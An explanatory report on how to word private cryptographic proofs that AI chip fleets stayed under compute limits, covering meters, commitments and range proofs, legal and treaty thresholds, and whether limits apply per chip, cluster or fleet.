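# What a Private Proof of AI Compute Compliance Should Claim

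## What is a private compute compliance proof, and why does its exact wording matter?

A private compute compliance proof is a cryptographic proof that the computing on a set of AI chips stayed below a limit. The prover is the company that operates the chips, or the developer that trains AI models on them. The verifier is whoever needs convincing, such as a regulator, a treaty body or an auditor. The proof can convince the verifier without requiring it to take the prover's word or see the prover's detailed usage records. But it guarantees only one exactly worded sentence, the *statement*, including any public numbers in it. However strong the mathematics, the proof doesn't settle anything the wording leaves open. Two statements that sound alike can differ so much that one forbids a large training run and the other allows it.

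### Why limit computing, and why prove it in private

AI developers have made their systems more capable largely by using more computing power, or compute, to train them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of the largest training runs at more than fourfold a year over a decade. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is therefore a rough proxy for what the model can do, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats it as one. Governments can also monitor and restrict compute, because large training runs need buildings full of power-hungry machines, states can limit who buys the best chips, and operations can be counted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) accordingly calls compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable.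 Data and algorithms mostly lack these properties because they are easy to copy.

The usual reason for a limit is worry about what the next models might make possible, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system that humans can no longer control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states may share this worry but not act on it alone, because one-sided restraint could put them at a disadvantage. Some of the pressure for limits now comes from inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies in late July 2026, that asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues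 that nearly any slowdown short of switching the chips off needs verified figures on compute. Even rules that never mention compute need these figures, because the obvious way to evade such rules is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

Nobody currently verifies such figures by technical means. Compute rules such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations rely on developers' own reports (Ansari; Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*).

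One remedy needs no cryptography. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every workload, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check the log. That may be good enough within one country. But the auditor would see users, models, code and datasets, which is a lot to disclose between rival states or wherever military work runs on the same chips. A private proof is meant for those cases. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even the fear of leaks could push developers to race harder.

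Nobody routinely uses private compute compliance proofs yet. The cryptographic tools are already being standardized outside AI. ISO/IEC (2026) has issued an international guideline on protecting privacy with them, and the reference document of ZKProof (2022), a standardization effort, includes a worked example of regulatory compliance for aircraft. The chips are further behind, and Ansari rates on-chip compute metering as still in need of research and development. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview from 1 December whose author disclaims expertise, says more broadly that the technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy. Proofs about whole AI workloads are harder than proofs about sums of counter readings. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* keeps them as a plan B in case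 they mature, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept for training runs to take about three years.

### What a chip counter records

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second. Most of the arithmetic in AI happens in what the chipmaker NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. One practical method of measuring their work does not tally the operations one by one. As Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, explain, the chip accumulates the clock cycles in which its Tensor Cores were busy, along with all clock cycles, and reports the ratio. A correction for clock speed then gives the fraction of peak speed that the chip reached:

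> fraction of peak = (busy cycles / all cycles) × (actual clock / maximum clock)

Multiplying this fraction by the chip's peak speed and the elapsed time gives the work done in FLOP. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-center chip, has a peak speed on 16-bit numbers of 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second. Suppose its Tensor Cores were busy in half of all cycles over one hour, while the clock ran at 80% of its maximum. The fraction is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the hour's work is 0.4 × 989×10^12 × 3,600, or about 1.4×10^18 FLOP.

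That figure is an estimate because the busy fraction is a true average over the interval, but the clock reading is a snapshot. The clock can move by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, so a single reading can be too high or too low. Averaging over many readings reduces the error. Petrie and Aarne mention other ways to get a count, including scanning the code a chip executes and inferring the work from its power draw.

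A more serious problem is that manufacturers built today's counters for debugging and performance tuning. O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset these counters, which makes them poor evidence against that user. They instead propose a secure meter outside the user's control, paired with a monotonic counter, whose value can only rise and survives a power cut. Because frequent writing wears out the memory that would hold this value, they suggest saving it at regular intervals, such as once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last save when the power fails.

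An hour is also a convenient *meter interval*, the shortest period for which a chip reports a usage figure. We assume that every chip produces this figure each hour and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip, so the operator cannot alter it unnoticed. The proof is only useful if this assumption holds, because a proof can be valid even when the readings it uses are false.

### A fleet for the arithmetic

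Limits with 25 zeros are hard to judge in the abstract, so take one operator whose *fleet*, meaning every chip it controls, amounts to 10,000 H100-equivalents. (A newer chip that does the work of several H100s counts as several.) Running at 40% of peak, the fleet performs

> 10,000 × 989×10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0×10^18 FLOP/s

which comes to about 3.4×10^23 FLOP a day. It reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

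The 40% is a fair guess for a well-run operation. Pedersen and colleagues consider 35–50% healthy for training, although their own review of a group of large internal clusters found an average of about 20%. At 20%, the example fleet would need 59 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about 3.8×10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, which the example fleet could match in 111 days at 40%. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier training typically uses more than 100,000 H100s, and a fleet of that size would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days at 40%.

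### How hidden numbers can satisfy a public inequality

The example fleet produces 240,000 hourly readings in one day. The operator wants to convince a verifier that the readings total no more than a public limit B, without revealing any of them.

The method starts with *commitments*. A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope: nobody else can read the number inside, and whoever sealed it cannot swap the number later. A common kind takes its name from the cryptographer Torben Pedersen (a different Pedersen from the one who wrote about counters). To commit to a reading m, the chip picks a random number r and computes

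> C = g^m · h^r

where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group, and nobody knows which power of g equals h. The random r hides m completely. To pass off a different reading as the content of the same C, the operator would have to find that unknown power, a problem for which ordinary computers have no feasible method. The chip signs C and gives m and r to the operator, who keeps them secret and passes only the signed C to the verifier.

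These commitments have a useful property, which is that multiplying them adds up their contents:

> C1 · C2 = g^(m1+m2) · h^(r1+r2)

The verifier can therefore multiply all 240,000 commitments together to get a commitment to the day's total, S, without opening any of them. Dividing g^B by this product gives a commitment to B − S, the unused part of the allowance. The operator then only has to show that this hidden number is not negative.

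Exponents in such a group wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a negative B − S would appear as an enormous positive number. To rule this out, the operator supplies a *range proof*, which commits to each binary digit of B − S separately and shows that each is 0 or 1 and that together they form the number in the original commitment. For B = 10^25, 84 binary digits are enough. Exponents in the usual groups run to about 256 binary digits, so if the operator exceeded the limit, B − S would wrap around to a number far too large for 84 digits, and the operator could not complete the proof. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2025), a draft specification for internet use, describes proofs of this family, including ones for Pedersen commitments and for ranges.

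This kind of procedure is called a *zero-knowledge proof*. The US standards institute NIST explains its parts with an RSA key, a large number N that is the product of two secret primes. The statement is that N is a valid key. The *instance* is the public data, here N, and the *witness* is the private data that makes the statement true, here the two primes. For the fleet, the instance is B, the list of chips, the day and the signed commitments, and the witness is the 240,000 readings with their random numbers.

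Two properties make the proof useful. *Soundness* protects the verifier because even a cheating prover has almost no chance of producing a passing proof of a false statement, a definition close to the one in zkjargon's *Soundness*. *Zero knowledge* protects the prover. The documentation of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that relies on such proofs, defines it to mean that the verifier learns nothing about the witness except that it exists and that the prover knew it.

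Zero-knowledge and soundness are both defined relative to the statement being proved. NIST's definition of zero-knowledge covers only information that "is not apparent in the statement", so the proof doesn't hide anything the verifier can deduce from the public statement. An operator that proves a separate limit for each hour discloses more about its working pattern than one that proves a single limit for the whole day, although both proofs are zero-knowledge. Soundness rules out a false total for the chips on the list, but it doesn't detect a chip missing from the list or correct a poorly chosen limit. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about verification in general, noting that robust evidence that a model took fewer than X operations to train still leaves open whether that rule addresses the concern behind it.

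### One inequality, many claims

In the terminology of ZKProof (2018), an instance and a *relation* together define a statement, the relation being the set of permissible pairs of instance and witness. To draft a compute limit is to choose the relation, and the plausible choices share one form:

> for every unit u in U and every period w in P: Σ_{t in w} c(u,t) ≤ B

Here t numbers the meter's hourly intervals. The reading c(u,t) is the quantity counted for unit u in hour t, and Σ adds up the readings for all hours in the period w. A unit can be a single chip or a group of chips, and for a group c(u,t) is the sum over its chips. U is the set of units that the limit covers, and P is the set of periods. The drafter chooses U, P, B and the quantity that c counts, and each candidate claim is one combination of these four choices.

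| Claim | Units U | Periods P | Quantity c and limit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit per chip | each chip | each calendar day | all FLOP on the chip; fixed B |
| Monthly limit per cluster | each cluster (a set of chips networked to work together) | each calendar month | all FLOP in the cluster; fixed B |
| Fleet limit, fixed window | the whole fleet as one unit | each calendar month | all FLOP in the fleet; fixed B |
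| Fleet limit, sliding window | the whole fleet | every 30-day stretch, whatever hour it starts | all FLOP in the fleet; fixed B |
| Rate-and-burst limit | the whole fleet | every stretch of any length | all FLOP in the fleet; B is a burst allowance plus a steady rate times the length |
| Lifetime total | each chip, or the fleet | one period, from the counter's start until now | all FLOP; fixed B |
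| Per-run total | each declared training run | the whole run | only FLOP that belong to the run; fixed B |
| Lineage total | each model | its whole history | FLOP for the model and for the earlier models it came from; fixed B |

The rate-and-burst limit departs slightly from the form because B depends on the length of w. The per-run and lineage totals depart from it more because they change the meaning of c. A chip counter records how much arithmetic took place but not what it was for, so the prover needs evidence beyond the readings to support claims about these totals.

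The words "for every" matter as much as the numerical limit. A monthly limit on the whole fleet requires proving one inequality per month, while a daily limit for every one of its 10,000 chips requires proving 300,000 inequalities over a 30-day month.

The wording can change the result even when the limit stays the same. Suppose B is 10^25 FLOP and the example fleet works for 30 days on one training job, which takes 1.03×10^25 FLOP. If the limit applies to the fleet in each calendar month, a job that starts on the first day of a 30-day month exceeds it on the last day, and the operator cannot prove compliance. If the limit applies to each chip instead, the operator can prove compliance every month without changing anything, because one chip at this speed needs about 800 years to reach the limit. Even with the fleet-wide limit, the operator can truthfully prove compliance for both months if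 the job starts on the 16th, because about 5.1×10^24 FLOP then falls in each month.

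## What do existing compute limits count, and can a chip meter count the same thing?

Compute limits already exist in law, and several treaty proposals contain stricter ones. Most limit the total FLOP for a single AI model, while the others limit a cluster's speed in FLOP/s. A chip meter counts the operations that one chip carried out in an hour, for any purpose. To compare meter readings with an existing limit, the drafter of a statement has to decide which operations count, and that decision can determine whether a job falls above or below the limit.

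### Limits in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced models if the cumulative compute behind it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Crossing the threshold is legal, and a developer may argue that its model is an exception. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, is a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says a company that modifies someone else's model may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

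These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed other parts of the Act. It did not roll back anything already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

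California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". It requires transparency and incident reports but does not forbid any training run. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the figure includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it through updates. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which never became law, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the thresholds were 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million for the original model, and 3×10^25 operations for fine-tuning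 such a model.

The United States has no such federal threshold today, but Executive Order 14110 set one from October 2023 to January 2025. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity in operations per second, whether or not anyone trained a model on them (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

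### Limits in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements go further and prohibit computing above a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which give figures. The strictest of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other three, also from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The H100 equivalents in the table assume 989 TFLOP/s per chip.

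| Proposal | Prohibited amount | Licensed or monitored amount | Prohibited speed | Licensed or monitored speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | from 10^22 FLOP | – | above 16 H100s (1.6×10^16 FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,100 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
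| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The prohibited amounts differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they consider setting the limit too high a much worse mistake than setting it too low. Their limit would prohibit training new models at the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24 FLOP), both of which are openly available.

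The two kinds of limit work together. Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster cannot quickly break the main prohibition by itself. It would, however, pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and developers can also link many small clusters. The fastest cluster Aguirre would permit could reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days at full speed.

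A meter is poorly suited to checking a speed limit, because the limit applies to a cluster's maximum speed and a meter records only the computation performed. Under Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, a cluster of 25,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would appear to comply, with a metered average of 9.9×10^18 FLOP/s, although its capacity is two and a half times the limit. Proving compliance requires a verified list of chips and their rated speeds, and meter readings add nothing to that proof.

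### A limit on a model and a meter on a chip

Amount limits seem to suit a meter better, but they apply to a model, and the meter does not record what the chip's work was for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes this as a drawback of a method that otherwise has the advantage of capturing all the work, whatever the training method. Answering a customer's question uses the same kind of matrix multiplications as testing a model or writing its training data.

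A meter gives an upper bound on the computing used for a model, provided that all of it took place on the metered chips during the metered period. In that case, a proof that the chips' total is below 10^25 FLOP also shows that the model is below it. But a total above the threshold does not show that any model is above it. Suppose the example fleet of 10,000 H100s spends a year answering users' questions and trains nothing. At 40% of peak, its meters will show about 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which is above both the European and the Californian thresholds, although no model has come near either. The operator would have nothing to report under either law but could not prove this with a fleet total.

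The upper bound also leaves out compute that the developer's own meters don't record. The developer may buy training data written by another company's model, which ran on that company's chips, or start from a model that someone trained earlier.

### Which operations count

**Executed or useful operations.** The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. The hardware method is the one already used for the example fleet, which multiplies chips, peak speed, utilisation and time. The architecture method starts from the model. For a common type of language model with P parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and D tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), the estimate is

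> C ≈ 6 · P · D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text, which gives 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

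The hardware method gives the number of operations the chips executed, provided that the utilisation figure comes from a counter of busy circuits, while 6PD gives the number that training requires in principle. Erben and colleagues compared the two for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. They propose requiring developers to report both and use the geometric mean. This is sensible for written reports but awkward for a private proof, because chips don't sign P or D, so the prover would need separate evidence that the values it used belong to the model it trained.

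**Recomputed work.** The second step of training uses the intermediate results of the first. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. Doing this for the whole model adds 2 operations per parameter per token, so the chips execute 8PD operations instead of 6PD, a third more. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave this work out of their count, but a chip meter includes it.

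The guidelines also exempt safety testing and experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned from them. Erben and colleagues would exempt abandoned branches of development too, because they think this work advances the field more than it advances any one model. The meter counts all of this compute, and the operator can subtract the exempt part only with evidence of what each hour's work was for.

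**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. The European Commission counts the computing used to produce such data unless the data are public. This includes rejected samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would have left out the computing for data that any other model could reuse, though they concede that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They would include the computing for data that depend on the current state of the model in training. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for one move and about 10^11 to train on it, so a rule that ignored the search would miss more than 99% of the computing.

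**Number formats.** Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, typically twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. But the meter described earlier records how long the Tensor Cores were busy, and converting that time into FLOP requires knowing the number format. If the statement assumes 16-bit arithmetic and the operator uses 8-bit, the reading is half of what it should be. Assuming 8-bit throughout prevents this undercount but doubles the reading for an operator who really uses 16-bit. Current counters can't settle which format was used afterwards because, as Erben and colleagues note, the utilisation figure does not separate 16-bit training from 8-bit inference on the same chip. A meter that records the format along with the busy cycles would solve the problem.

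A drafter could instead weight each operation by the length of its numbers in bits. A busy cycle would then count the same in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, because the chip does twice as many 8-bit operations and each has half the weight. But this would depart from the European rule and would halve the count for 8-bit training with the same number of operations. That is hard to justify if shorter numbers reduce capability only slightly. Erben and colleagues report only a marginal difference between 32-bit and 16-bit training for the same number of operations.

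The laws also differ on integer arithmetic. SB 53 includes it, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. On a literal reading, a developer that moved part of its training to integer arithmetic would lower its count under the AI Act but not under SB 53.

The crudest option is to count chip-hours, the hours for which each chip is switched on, regardless of utilisation. At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million H100-hours. A limit of that many chip-hours needs only an on-off record, which is harder to get wrong than a count of busy cycles, and it still guarantees that 16-bit work stayed below 10^25 FLOP. But it overcounts by a lot, so the example fleet would use up the allowance in under 12 days instead of 29.

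### One job, five totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, using 16-bit arithmetic. By the formula, this takes 6 × 2×10^11 × 7×10^12 = 8.4×10^24 FLOP. Recomputing the intermediate results adds 2.8×10^24. An existing model of the same size also generated 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, of which the developer kept a tenth for training and published none. At 2 operations per parameter per token, generating this text adds 2.0×10^24. Abandoned experiments add another 1.5×10^24. All of this took the example fleet 43 days.

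| Counting rule | Total in FLOP | Below 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations only (6PD) | 8.4×10^24 | yes |
| Commission guidelines (training and all private synthetic data) | 1.04×10^25 | no |
| Everything the chips executed | 1.47×10^25 | no |
| The same executed work in 8-bit, on a meter that assumes 16-bit | 7.4×10^24 | yes |
| Chip-hours at 16-bit peak speed | 3.7×10^25 | no |

The highest total is five times the lowest. The fourth row should worry a verifier most, because its total is false but would still pass a flawless proof.

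A limit on executed operations is the easiest to prove because it needs no evidence beyond the meter. To give this developer as much room as the Commission's rule does at 10^25, the limit would have to be about 1.4×10^25. But another developer could then avoid recomputation and synthetic data and use the whole allowance for training. Any conversion between the two rules is therefore too strict for some developers or too loose for others.

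The written rules also tolerate some estimation error, whereas a range proof fails if the total exceeds B by a single FLOP. The European Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the developer had estimated 8.0×10^24, its true count of 1.04×10^25 would have been exactly at the edge of that margin, and the developer could have believed in good faith that it was below the threshold. A drafter who wants a tolerance has to build it into B or into the meter's stated accuracy.

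### Is computing the right thing to limit?

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as a regulatory trigger. Training compute tracks capability through *scaling laws*, the observed regularity that a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute grows. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when a regulator can still impose precautions, whereas tests of capability need a finished model. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model or its data. A developer who uses less compute to evade the trigger will generally get a worse model. The trigger also spares small companies, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024.

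They would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and leave out fine-tuning and other later stages. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that the later stages usually amounted to about 1% of its compute, with 14% the highest share they knew of apart from one small robotics model. The second argument has quickly become weaker. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute on later training to improve its reasoning. The broader European and Californian definitions now look like the safer choice, and they also suit a meter better because a meter cannot separate the stages.

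The main objection to compute limits is that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. The first two also change over time. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so the models that fall under a fixed limit become more capable. Later training can have effects out of proportion to the compute it uses. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Models can also gain ability by using more compute when they answer a question, and training totals don't include that compute.

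Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then determine what the developer must do. Errors matter less in a filter than in a prohibition. This defence works for the AI Act and SB 53, where exceeding the threshold mainly triggers duties to test and report. It does not apply to the treaty proposals, in which the threshold itself separates legal from illegal training. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research into better algorithms, so that the capability available below the limit rises more slowly, and they allow for changes to the thresholds.

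People disagree even about whether thresholds should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, but Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because it now covers too many older models for a regulator to examine closely. They also suggest a review twice a year. The Commission already has the power to adjust the figure.

A private proof can accommodate such revisions easily, because B is a public input that the verifier can change between periods. Changing what the statement counts is much harder. For example, if the chips in service do not record number formats, a regulator that later wants an exact count of 8-bit operations may have to wait for new firmware or new chips.

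## Should the limit apply to each chip, each cluster or the whole fleet?

One set of hourly readings can support a limit on each chip, each cluster or the operator's whole fleet. The only difference is which chips' commitments the verifier multiplies together. The choice matters because a large training job runs on thousands of chips at once. If the limit covers less than the whole job, the job's total can still be any size, and if it covers more, it also counts work unrelated to training.

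### What a limit on each chip guarantees

Suppose each of N chips may average at most r FLOP/s over a period of T seconds. One chip then performs at most r·T FLOP, and adding up the N inequalities gives

> total ≤ N · r · T

A per-chip proof establishes r and T but not N, the number of chips, so it doesn't limit total compute unless something else fixes N. For example, 100,000 H100s that are each limited to 10% of peak, or 9.89×10^13 FLOP/s, can together perform 9.9×10^18 FLOP/s and reach 10^25 FLOP in 11.7 days, even though every chip complies in every hour.

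Solving the inequality for N shows that a computation of H FLOP needs at least H/(r·T) chips. Shavit (2023) uses this relation in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes checking training rules by inspecting chips. To perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, an operator needs about 320 H100s at full speed or 3,200 at a tenth of it. A limit of 10% of peak therefore rules out such a computation only if the operator has fewer than 3,200 chips, and the verifier has to learn the operator's chip count by other means. Baker and colleagues' scheme for compute accounting likewise works only if the verifier can separately establish how much computing the chips could have done.

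If the statement expresses the limit r as a percentage of peak, each new generation of chips gets a larger allowance, while a limit in FLOP/s stays the same.

A per-chip limit may restrict honest operators more than they expect. If 10,000 chips are each limited to 10% of peak, the fleet can do at most as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed. An operator that runs 2,000 of the chips at 50% and leaves the rest idle does the same amount of work but breaks the limit. The per-chip limit implies a fleet limit of N·r·T, but the converse does not hold.

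A per-chip claim is useful for showing that particular chips were idle or slow, which some treaty proposals require. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors power off any hardware whose use they cannot verify and keep checking that it stays off. Two of the eight proposals they compare also restrict a chip's speed or number formats. A signed reading near zero would support a claim that a chip was off, but it shows only that the Tensor Cores did no work. The chip's general-purpose circuits could still have done arithmetic at a lower speed.

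Per-chip claims are the simplest to check. The verifier needs only one chip's readings, not information about neighbouring chips, cables or the owner's other hardware. If the operator sells the chip, the claim moves with it. If a proof fails, the verifier knows which chip to inspect. A chip could even enforce its own limit by slowing down, since its own counter is enough to detect when it reaches the limit.

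### Where a cluster begins and ends

To add up a cluster's readings, someone has to decide which chips belong to it, because the readings don't include this information. The operator lists the chips in the public part of the statement, and the proof guarantees the sum for that list. Whether the list matches a real cluster depends on facts about buildings, cables and workloads.

**Physical site.** A building is easy to identify and inspect, but operators now build clusters that span more than one. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt data center that is part of a one-gigawatt cluster. If the rest of the cluster consists of similar buildings, a per-building limit would allow the cluster nearly seven times the limit. A per-building limit could also count the separate clusters of unrelated customers as one, because they can share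 a building.

A cluster can be defined by the network connections between its machines. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 Gbit/s (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed raising the networking figure to 300 Gbit/s in its rule to implement the order (Mayer Brown, 2024). The proposed definition covered machines "transitively connected" by such links (Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*). If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C aren't directly linked.

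This definition is precise, but its result depends on the threshold chosen. A data center might have three halls of 40,000 H100s each, with fast networks inside the halls and links of 200 Gbit/s from the first hall to the second and from the second to the third. With a threshold of 100 Gbit/s, the halls form one cluster of 120,000 chips with a peak speed of 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s, which the operator must report. With a threshold of 300 Gbit/s, they are three clusters of 4.0×10^19 FLOP/s each, and the operator has nothing to report.

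Scher and colleagues define their "covered chip cluster" much more broadly. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if the operator has networked them to perform workloads together. The cluster is subject to monitoring if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed (15,824 TFLOP/s) or memory (1,280 GB). For example, three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would count, even without a cable between them.

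The thresholds are meant to exempt ordinary users. A link of 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centers, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce, because small clusters are harder to find.

Of the three tests, joint work comes closest to the purpose of a compute limit, but it is the hardest to use in a private proof. Inspectors can check an address or a cable, but a meter reading shows only how much a chip computed, not which other chips worked on the same job. The draft agreement also forbids breaking up or reassigning chips to escape the definition. A court or an inspector can apply that rule by examining the operator's reasons, which a range proof does not show.

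Even with a perfect definition of a cluster, a limit on each cluster has the same gap as a limit on each chip. An operator with K clusters, each allowed B FLOP, can perform K·B in total. Rahman found that limits on individual clusters do not by themselves bound training spread across many of them. Rahman proposes requiring registration of every cluster that exceeds either a speed or a memory threshold, and tracking the chips themselves. The memory threshold is needed because memory limits how large a model a cluster can hold, and chips of similar speed can have very different amounts of it. The current definition by Scher and colleagues includes both thresholds. Rahman expects the memory threshold to make evasion more expensive and easier to notice, but not impossible.

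### What a fleet total adds

A fleet total covers every chip the operator controls, however they are grouped. Because no reading is negative, if the whole fleet stayed below B, so did every cluster, building and job within it. The operator gains nothing by moving chips between sites or changing the network.

A limit on the whole fleet can be enough for a small operator. A fleet of 800 H100s running at 40% of peak all year performs just under 10^25 FLOP. The operator can prove this with one inequality, without explaining what any chip was doing.

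A fleet limit restricts training less when the fleet does more legitimate work of other kinds, because the total counts all the work together. Suppose nine tenths of the example fleet's yearly 1.2×10^26 FLOP is customer service and a tenth, or 1.2×10^25, is research and training. A yearly fleet limit that lets this business continue has to be at least 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Under that limit, the operator could also stop serving customers and train with ten times the compute it previously used for research and training.

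One way to tighten the bound is to subtract the computing used for permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how an operator could show that its chips were busy with permitted tasks, by rerunning samples of their work and classifying the rest. If the verified uses account for nearly all the computing the chips could have done, too little remains for a violation.

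This method subtracts one large number from another, so a small percentage error in the estimate of permitted work can change the conclusion. Suppose the example fleet performed 1.2×10^26 FLOP and inspectors attribute 1.15×10^26 of it to customer service. The remaining 5×10^24 is below the limit of 10^25. But if the inspectors' figure is 5% too high, the true remainder is about 1.1×10^25, which is above the limit. The conclusion holds only if the estimate is accurate to about 4%. Recomputation alone can cause a larger error. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the chips executed 1.5×10^25 FLOP for a training run declared at 10^25.

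### Where the fleet itself ends

Even a fleet total can leave out part of a large training effort, because the operator may belong to a group of companies, rent chips from others or share a run with another operator.

If "operator" means a single company, a corporate group with five subsidiaries has five fleets and five allowances. Heim and colleagues place duties on the legal entity that owns and runs data centers, not on each building. For high-risk customers, they suggest identifying the *beneficial owner*, the party that ultimately owns or controls a company, as banks do. A fleet limit could likewise add up the chips of all companies under the same ultimate control.

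Partnerships are harder because a test of common control would probably count the partners' chips as separate fleets, even though the partners may work on the same models. Heim and colleagues point to AI developers with close financial ties to their cloud providers, such as OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon.

Ownership records are fairly good. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the owner of a chip is often not the one using it.

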